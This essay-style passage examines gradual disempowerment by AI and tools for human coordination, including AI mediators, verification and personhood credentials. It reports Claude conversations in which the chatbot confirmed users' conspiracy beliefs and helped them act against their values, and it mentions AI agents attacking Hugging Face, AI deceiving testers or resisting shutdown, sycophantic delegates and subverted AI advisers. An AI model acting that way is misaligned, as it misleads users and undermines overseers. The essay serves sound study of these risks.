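In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting a slow loss of influence by tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is narrower in scope. It examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. The lead author worked at Anthropic at the time, and two of the other authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

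The study counts a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. Since a conversation seldom reveals someone's real values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for these things to happen. Claude models rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

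About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) showed severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. In the worst cases, Claude assured users over dozens of messages that relatives, colleagues or secret services were conspiring against them. Severe potential for the other two kinds of disempowerment was rarer but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

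About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of all use.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret something don't always tell the chatbot.

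In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why. Claude, the people who rated it, or what they were willing to tell it may have changed.

The ratings have other weaknesses. When the researchers checked them against human ratings, more than 95% were within one level, but on a four-level scale that means "moderate" counts as close enough to "severe". The study also covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation by itself, so it can't track someone who becomes dependent over months.

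Even perfect ratings wouldn't measure humanity's influence. By the study's definition, a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values is empowered. Everybody on Earth could be empowered in this sense while AI systems made every important decision. Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual empowerment and humanity's influence are connected because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that doesn't reflect the people's values, but the study doesn't test this.

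When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, the most common subject was what other people were thinking. Coordination depends on such beliefs, as when Ana decides whether to strike based on what she believes Ben is thinking. Most of these conversations were probably about partners, relatives and colleagues rather than joint action, but a chatbot that confirms people's suspicions of one another could make it harder for them to cooperate.

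### Would well-aligned AI prevent a slow loss?

Critics of the gradual account doubt that humans would slowly lose influence if AI did what its users wanted. Suppose every shareholder, minister and voter had an honest AI adviser that was cleverer than any human expert. Before a company's directors handed it over to AI managers, they could ask their advisers whether they would still control the company in ten years. If the answer was no, the directors would choose a different arrangement out of self-interest, without having to coordinate with anyone outside the company.

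These critics think the people who own or command the AI might instead keep its benefits while everyone else lost power. Or the AI might not be aligned after all, in which case the danger is a takeover. They ask for a concrete story of how the owners would lose out, since most shareholders today know little about what their companies do, yet still collect the profits. They also argue that if an economy served machines while people starved, a politician who promised to change it should win easily.

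Humans would still be dominant if a few owners ruled, as they would be under the rule by powerful people that Dennett feared, but this would give the warehouse workers little reassurance.

One reply from defenders of the gradual account is that most AI systems will work for organisations, which often pursue their own survival and growth whoever is nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. The example is weaker than it seems, because the monarchy's loss of power looks more like a violent takeover followed by peaceful surrenders. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, James II fled in 1688, and later monarchs knew what could happen if they resisted.

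Another reply is that wealth doesn't protect people from bad ideas. A billionaire can pick up political opinions from anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money. Similarly, AI systems that owned nothing might persuade the people who owned everything to hand over control. Critics answer that people would own those AI systems too and could pay for other systems to argue the opposite.

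Defenders also doubt that people would take good advice. Leaders already appoint advisers who tell them what they want to hear, and an obedient AI might do the same for a user who preferred not to know the truth. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this, as users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, which may mean that people like being misled only until they notice.

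The reply I would expect to trouble an honest adviser most is about competition.

Even if everyone received and believed the same warning, a company that waited a week for human approval could lose to one that decided in seconds. If half the world's governments let their advisers negotiate a treaty to slow the race and the other half refused, the race would continue. Advice can inform people, but they also need a way to hold one another to an agreement. A majority shareholder may be able to stay in power alone, while workers and small countries mostly can't. AI could make agreements easier to negotiate and check, so the objection doesn't defeat the critics' case. But it does mean that people would still have to solve the problem of coordination after solving the technical problem of alignment.

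The two accounts can also both be true. If competition pushes organisations to hand decisions to AI, they would do so before they knew whether it was safe, and a hostile AI would then have less control left to seize.

### The accounts side by side

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | AI systems seek power against human wishes | AI replaces human labour and thought | Many smaller harms weaken society |
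| Speed | Fast, perhaps after long hidden preparation | Years or decades | Slow build-up, then sudden collapse |
| Role of coordination | A defence that AI must avoid or defeat | Losing it makes resistance harder | Losing it is part of the damage |
| Warning signs | AI deceives its testers or resists shutdown | AI earns more of the income and makes more of the decisions | Manipulation, cyberattacks and distrust spread |
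| Main remedy | Align AI and keep the ability to stop it | Keep institutions answerable to people, with international limits on AI | Reduce the smaller harms before they combine |

Remedies for a sudden takeover are much further along than remedies for a slow loss of influence. Companies already test AI systems for deception, while Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

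There is little survey evidence on how researchers weigh these accounts. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of 75 people who worked on AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligent AI, a slower loss of control, war and deliberate misuse. The respondents disagreed widely about which was most likely, and most were unsure of their own answers.

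A much larger 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences found a median estimate of 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question did not distinguish between the fast and slow routes. Some individuals give the slow route a much higher probability. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction.

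## Could people notice in time and rebuild their ability to act together?

Premise 4 is that people will not repair or replace trusted communication in time. It differs from the other premises because the damage itself may make it harder for people to fix. For example, workers who doubt every message will struggle to organize a campaign for more trustworthy ones.

People struggle more with some repairs than with others. Ana and Ben can agree on a codeword and start using it the same day, whatever anyone else does. A limit on replacing workers with AI achieves little unless most rival companies or countries also accept it. Premise 4 is therefore much more plausible for the limit than for the codeword.

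### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that two accounts of a slow loss of influence, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, are implausible because they include only feedback that makes the risk worse. Both leave little room for negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it, so society in these scenarios resists little as it moves towards catastrophe.

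Jedlička lists several ways in which people could change the course of events:

- People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and fear of AI could likewise have large effects before AI does.
- People who lose work or freedom organize, and people whose income depends on AI organize against them.
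- Early choices are hard to undo. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and decisions about how to train or release AI may last as long.
- Countries have different laws and institutions, so AI will spread at different speeds and may meet more resistance in one place than another.
- Some people grow attached to AI companions. Others rebel when they feel that AI limits their choices, a response psychologists call *reactance*.

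If such reactions became strong enough to redirect AI development before the most powerful systems arrived, Jedlička would call this a "social singularity". A prediction that AI will take over could then prove false because people believed it and reacted to it.

The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider revolt but expect AI surveillance and policing to suppress it. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would work, and Jedlička's historical examples are mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, lost. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose work Jedlička cites, concluded that farmers were slow to bring the machines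 back. Farmers still needed the labourers at harvest, and many saved little money by using the machines. An employer who no longer needed the labourers would have had less reason to give way.

Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was meant to remove, and that a slow loss of influence could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The paper does not estimate how likely people are to succeed, but it suggests that a smooth decline is one of several possibilities.

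### Why people facing the same threat may not unite

In 2022 many digital artists thought AI image generators were too crude to threaten their income. Within a year the pictures had improved so much that some artists were losing work. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) ask why people whom AI will harm later, such as lawyers, don't help the people it is harming now.

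Their model has two sides. A "pro-human movement" wants AI to assist people rather than replace them, and an "AI replacement movement" opposes such limits. The first side has split into *m* parts and the second into *n* parts, and the second has *s* times the resources of the first. They fight a series of battles, each between one part of either side, and the front line moves one step after each. The pro-human movement wins the conflict if it gets *n* victories ahead and loses if it falls *m* behind. Its chance of winning any one battle is 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* = *sm*/*n*, and its chance of winning the whole conflict is

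q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n))

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *x* is exactly 1.

Suppose the replacement side has ten times the resources but has split into ten equal companies. A united movement is as strong as any one company, so it has an even chance of winning each battle. To win overall, it has to get ten victories ahead before it falls one behind, which has a 1 in 11 chance of happening, or about 9%. If the movement splits in two, each half loses two battles out of three, and the chance of overall victory drops to 0.07%.

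Unity isn't always best in this model. If the two sides had equal resources and the replacement side were still split into ten parts, a united movement would win 90% of the time, while a movement split into four parts would win 97% of the time, because each extra part lets the movement survive another defeat. The case for complete unity applies when the opponent is strong, as Park and Tegmark assume AI companies are.

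The model then asks whether each member will agree to unite. Uniting costs a member *c* now. Victory brings a benefit *b* in every later year, and *r* measures how steeply the member discounts the future. Everybody has to agree, and a member refuses if

(b/c) × (q_united − q_divided) / (e^r − 1) < 1

With the figures above, unity raises the chance of victory by 9 percentage points. A patient member, with *r* = 0.05, agrees if the yearly benefit is at least 57% of the cost, while an impatient member, with *r* = 0.5, agrees only if it is more than seven times the cost.

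Park and Tegmark derive five reasons for refusing to unite. *Myopic* members care too little about the future. *Naive* members underestimate what they stand to lose, and *collaborationists* expect to gain if AI replaces people. *Defeatists* think the other side is too strong for uniting to help, while *complacent* members think it is too weak for uniting to be necessary. A campaigner who says that AI is unstoppable may therefore harm the movement as much as a company that calls AI harmless does.

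Requiring everybody to agree makes the model too pessimistic in one way, because most strikes need only a majority and one person can't veto them. It also makes the model too optimistic, because nobody in it can stay out and still benefit from other people's unity. Real people often can, and this temptation to free-ride is one of the main reasons movements struggle to recruit.

Park and Tegmark's best example of success is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won contractual protections against AI after nearly five months. During the strike Justine Bateman, a member of both the writers' and actors' unions, warned that in three years they would no longer have the leverage. The case fits the model, but it also fits the simpler idea that workers should strike while employers still need them.

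### What people managed to do in 2026

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other American state attorneys general sued in October. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. In November, California sued over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

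This is the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička expects. It didn't require unanimity, because any state can sue without waiting for the other 49. But lawsuits work best for harms with an identifiable victim and company. A parent can sue over a child's injury, for example, while it is hard to see whom a citizen could sue over a general loss of human influence in the previous ten years.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also from November, sought wider agreement. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

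The text of the Paris Call was authentic and nobody doubted who had signed it, yet the governments and companies that matter most didn't commit themselves to any major sacrifices. Better protection against deepfakes wouldn't have changed that, so the episode is weak evidence that coordination fails because people can't trust the messages they receive.

Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The organizers objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. So people who disagree about much of AI policy can quickly find a complaint they share. But signing takes little effort, so *c* in the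 model was close to zero, and the statement is weak evidence of whether a lawyer would give up a month's pay to support an illustrator.

### An AI mediator

AI might itself make it easier for people to agree. The most thorough test so far comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works like this:

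1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with those predicted votes.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts and criticize the winner, and the system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account.

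The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, so a skilled one might have done better.

People's views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points in the main experiments. In the first of these, the proportion of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when people only read one another's opinions. The machine's statements also reflected dissenters' views. Dissenters made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements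 and 36% after the round of criticism.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change.

The improvement may come from having a mediator rather than from AI, since opinions seemed to converge just as much when a human mediator wrote the winning statement. AI's main advantage is that it needs seconds where the human mediators needed minutes and could in principle read a thousand opinions, though nobody had tried that in these experiments. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, and then combining the tables ten at a time. Residents could check the result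 at every level. If the AI instead drew a single statement from all 1,000 opinions at once, they could hardly tell whether it had made up some of the opinions.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes critics who think that a system built to produce consensus may get in the way of real deliberation, and that the designers' choice of target and training data already favours one idea of good discussion. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics don't take part, any consensus will be among people who trust AI.

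People who do take part still have to read, write and return for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) calls human attention the remaining limit and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people may not feel bound by a compromise they never discussed.

Four hundred workers could also use the Habermas Machine to agree on a list of demands and still all turn up for work on Monday, because agreeing on demands doesn't let any of them know whether the others will walk out.

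### Negotiators, inspectors and track records

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a different design that could help with that, in which AI mediators hear each side's private information and don't pass it on. Suppose every worker told such a mediator how large a strike would have to be before they would join it. If at least 250 were willing to join a strike of 250, the mediator would announce the strike to everyone at once, so nobody would have to risk going first. Otherwise it would stay silent, and the company would never learn who had been ready to walk out.

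The idea is older than AI. Callisto, an American non-profit, lets survivors of sexual assault record who attacked them and acts only if a second person names the same attacker. AI would be most useful when people's conditions for joining in are more complicated, for example if the night shift will strike only over safety and the drivers only over pay.

In the same sketches, AI delegates would bargain for companies or countries while a neutral system searched for a deal they all preferred. A researcher interviewed in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, published by the British research funding agency ARIA, says that AI agents can already negotiate, carry out and enforce an agreement from start to finish. Forethought is more cautious when the stakes are large, because it thinks that nobody can yet make such systems secure enough and that a delegate might please its user in the short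 run at the expense of the user's real interests. Experiments by Paliskara and colleagues are another reason for caution, because agents bargaining for different users usually did worse than one agent serving them all.

Verification could do more for the race between AI companies. Two companies might each be willing to slow down if they could be sure the other had, but neither wants to show a rival its records. An AI inspector could read one company's files, tell the other only whether the company had kept its word, and then delete what it had read. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests the same for arms treaties. Such an inspector is also among the hardest of the proposed tools to build, because a company could cheat by preparing false records for it.

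Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) also proposes a tool that tracks reliability. It would collect a public figure's past statements, check the facts, compare the predictions with what happened, and note which promises the person kept. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. A union member could then look up how often a leader had followed through on threats to strike. But many public statements are too vague to score, and people with bad records might sue or set up trackers that flatter them.

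Timing is central to Forethought's case, because a tool that arrives a few months earlier could exist before the danger it guards against. One group can usually start building without anyone's permission. Forethought suggests that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools. That seems a reasonable bet for the simpler tools, but somebody has to persuade the companies to let the inspectors in, which is another coordination problem.

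### Who else could use these tools, and who would control them?

A confidential mediator can help people organize a cartel as well as a strike. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings, coup plots and AI companies colluding against everyone else among the dangers. It expects the benefits to be larger, partly because the rest of society could use the same tools to resist, and partly because someone will build them anyway.

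This argument has some merit, because a mediator helps thirty thousand strangers much more than thirty officers who can already meet in person. But Forethought also expects businesses to adopt the tools before governments and the wider public do, and the tools may cost enough to run that wealthy users benefit first. A cartel might have them several years before consumers do.

People who coordinate through AI also depend on whoever runs it. The workers' mediator would hold a list of everyone ready to strike. Its operator could sell the list to the company, or report that only 180 workers were willing when the true number was 260. The strike would then fail even though no outsider had forged a message. Davidson and colleagues describe a military version of this, in which plotters take over an AI adviser that every officer trusts.

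One proposed answer is *attestation*, in which a special chip produces cryptographic proof that a computer is running a particular program and nothing else. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators*, a forum post, argues that AI laboratories could then negotiate safety agreements through a language model, trusting only the hardware and the code rather than any person or organization. But in October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract its secret keys and fake the proof. The proof also doesn't show whether the language model is biased.

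People don't need to trust a mediator for a simple count. With a technique called *secure multiparty computation*, a group's computers can jointly work out how many members said yes without any of them seeing another's answer. But a group that wants more from its mediator, such as judgement or a well-worded compromise, has to trust it more.

### Proving who is real

These tools fail if 200 of the workers who say yes don't exist. *Personhood credentials* are meant to prevent this. In a 2024 paper of that name, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed that an issuer, perhaps a government, give each person one credential after checking that they are human and don't already have one. The person's phone can prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. Each website sees its own pseudonym for that person, so it can stop them from opening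 a hundred accounts, but two websites can't match their pseudonyms to find out that they share a visitor.

The largest attempt at this is World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI that scans people's irises. By the end of 2025 it had scanned fewer than 20 million people, against a goal of a billion. Spain and Kenya had ordered it to stop collecting scans, and Brazil had stopped it from paying for them. By the end of 2026, European Union countries have to offer citizens a digital identity wallet that could carry similar credentials, but most websites don't yet ask for such credentials.

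The main weakness of credentials is that people can sell or lend them. In 2023 the news site CoinDesk reported that traders in China were selling access to verified World accounts for as little as $30. At that price, an employer could buy a thousand fake supporters for $30,000. A thousand ordinary bot accounts cost far less, so credentials would make Schroeder and colleagues' swarms more expensive without eliminating them. A credential also proves only that a human was involved at some point, and an AI can write every message afterwards. A government that issues credentials can also refuse them to its opponents or give them to citizens it has invented.

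*Signed content* concerns the message instead of the sender. A camera or AI program attaches a digitally signed record of a picture's origin and edits. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the main standard, C2PA, and since 2025 Google's Pixel phones have signed every photo they take. But few viewers see the record. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video carrying such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which it put in the video's description. A California law will require large platforms to display this information from January 2027.

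Signatures on pictures can also mislead. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer found that one of its cameras could be made to sign an image it hadn't taken. Even a camera that works perfectly will sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. And if signing becomes normal, people may dismiss anything unsigned, including a genuine video from a protester who removed its signature for fear of the police.

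Meeting in person is the oldest method and still the best for small groups. Signal and WhatsApp let two people compare a code on their phones when they meet. If the codes match, nobody between them is reading or changing their messages. Billions of people have this feature, but few seem to use it. In a 2017 laboratory study by Elham Vaziripour and colleagues, 14% of participants managed the check when they had only been told about the threat. With instruction, 79% did, but they took more than 11 minutes on average.

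The check confirms that Ana is talking to the person she met, but not that he is on her side. Mark Kennedy, a British police officer, lived among environmental activists for seven years under a false name before they exposed him in 2010. Neither a credential nor a matching code would have revealed that he was working for the police.

All the digital methods here also depend on cryptography, so their operators will have to replace any parts that turn out to have the weaknesses AI found in 2026. Even so, premise 4 looks weakest here, because the tools exist and a union or a newspaper can adopt most of them without waiting for the rest of the world.

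### Can technology make promises binding?

Agreements between rivals are harder. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers whether competition could push the world towards an outcome almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they won the fights over land. A world government could prevent such an outcome, and so could defences strong enough for people to ignore their rivals. Without either, people would need to cooperate very well.

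Small groups sometimes rebuild their ability to act together without advanced technology. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, helped by being able to see one another's boats. Governments would find it harder to enforce limits on AI because they can't see what a rival's data centre is computing.

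Assadi takes two classic obstacles to agreement from the study of war. The first is private information. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, war would cost each of them 10, and both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning. The first country expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and the second expects 40 − 10 = 30, so any peaceful division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. But if the first privately puts its chances at 80% and the second puts the first's chances at 40%, the first demands at least 70 and the second at least 50, and no division of 100 can satisfy both.

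The first country could try to prove its strength, but showing where its submarines are would make them easier to sink. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a claim without revealing anything else, might one day solve this. Reliable lie detectors might also show whether a leader was bluffing. Assadi adds that technology could just as well improve deception.

The second obstacle is that nobody can enforce a promise between sovereign states. Even if two countries accept a 60–40 division, the one that gains territory may use it to grow stronger and then demand the rest. Each side could deposit money with a third party and lose it if it cheats, but this works only if the deposit is worth more than the gain from cheating. If the prize is a decisive lead in AI, perhaps no government or company could deposit enough.

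Rivals might instead build "treaty bots" together, robots that would enforce an agreement even if one side changed its mind. Each side would have to be certain that the other hadn't tampered with the design. Assadi doubts that they could safely assume this, and cites a 2015 contest to write software for checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads. The software had to cheat secretly while looking honest to expert judges who read the code. The winning program changed how much of the data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead.

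Assadi also doubts that advanced AI systems could avoid the problem by showing one another their code, since those systems may be as hard to read as today's models. A treaty bot that ran on such a system would be hard to read for the same reason, unlike the program that fooled the judges in 2015, which they could read line by line.
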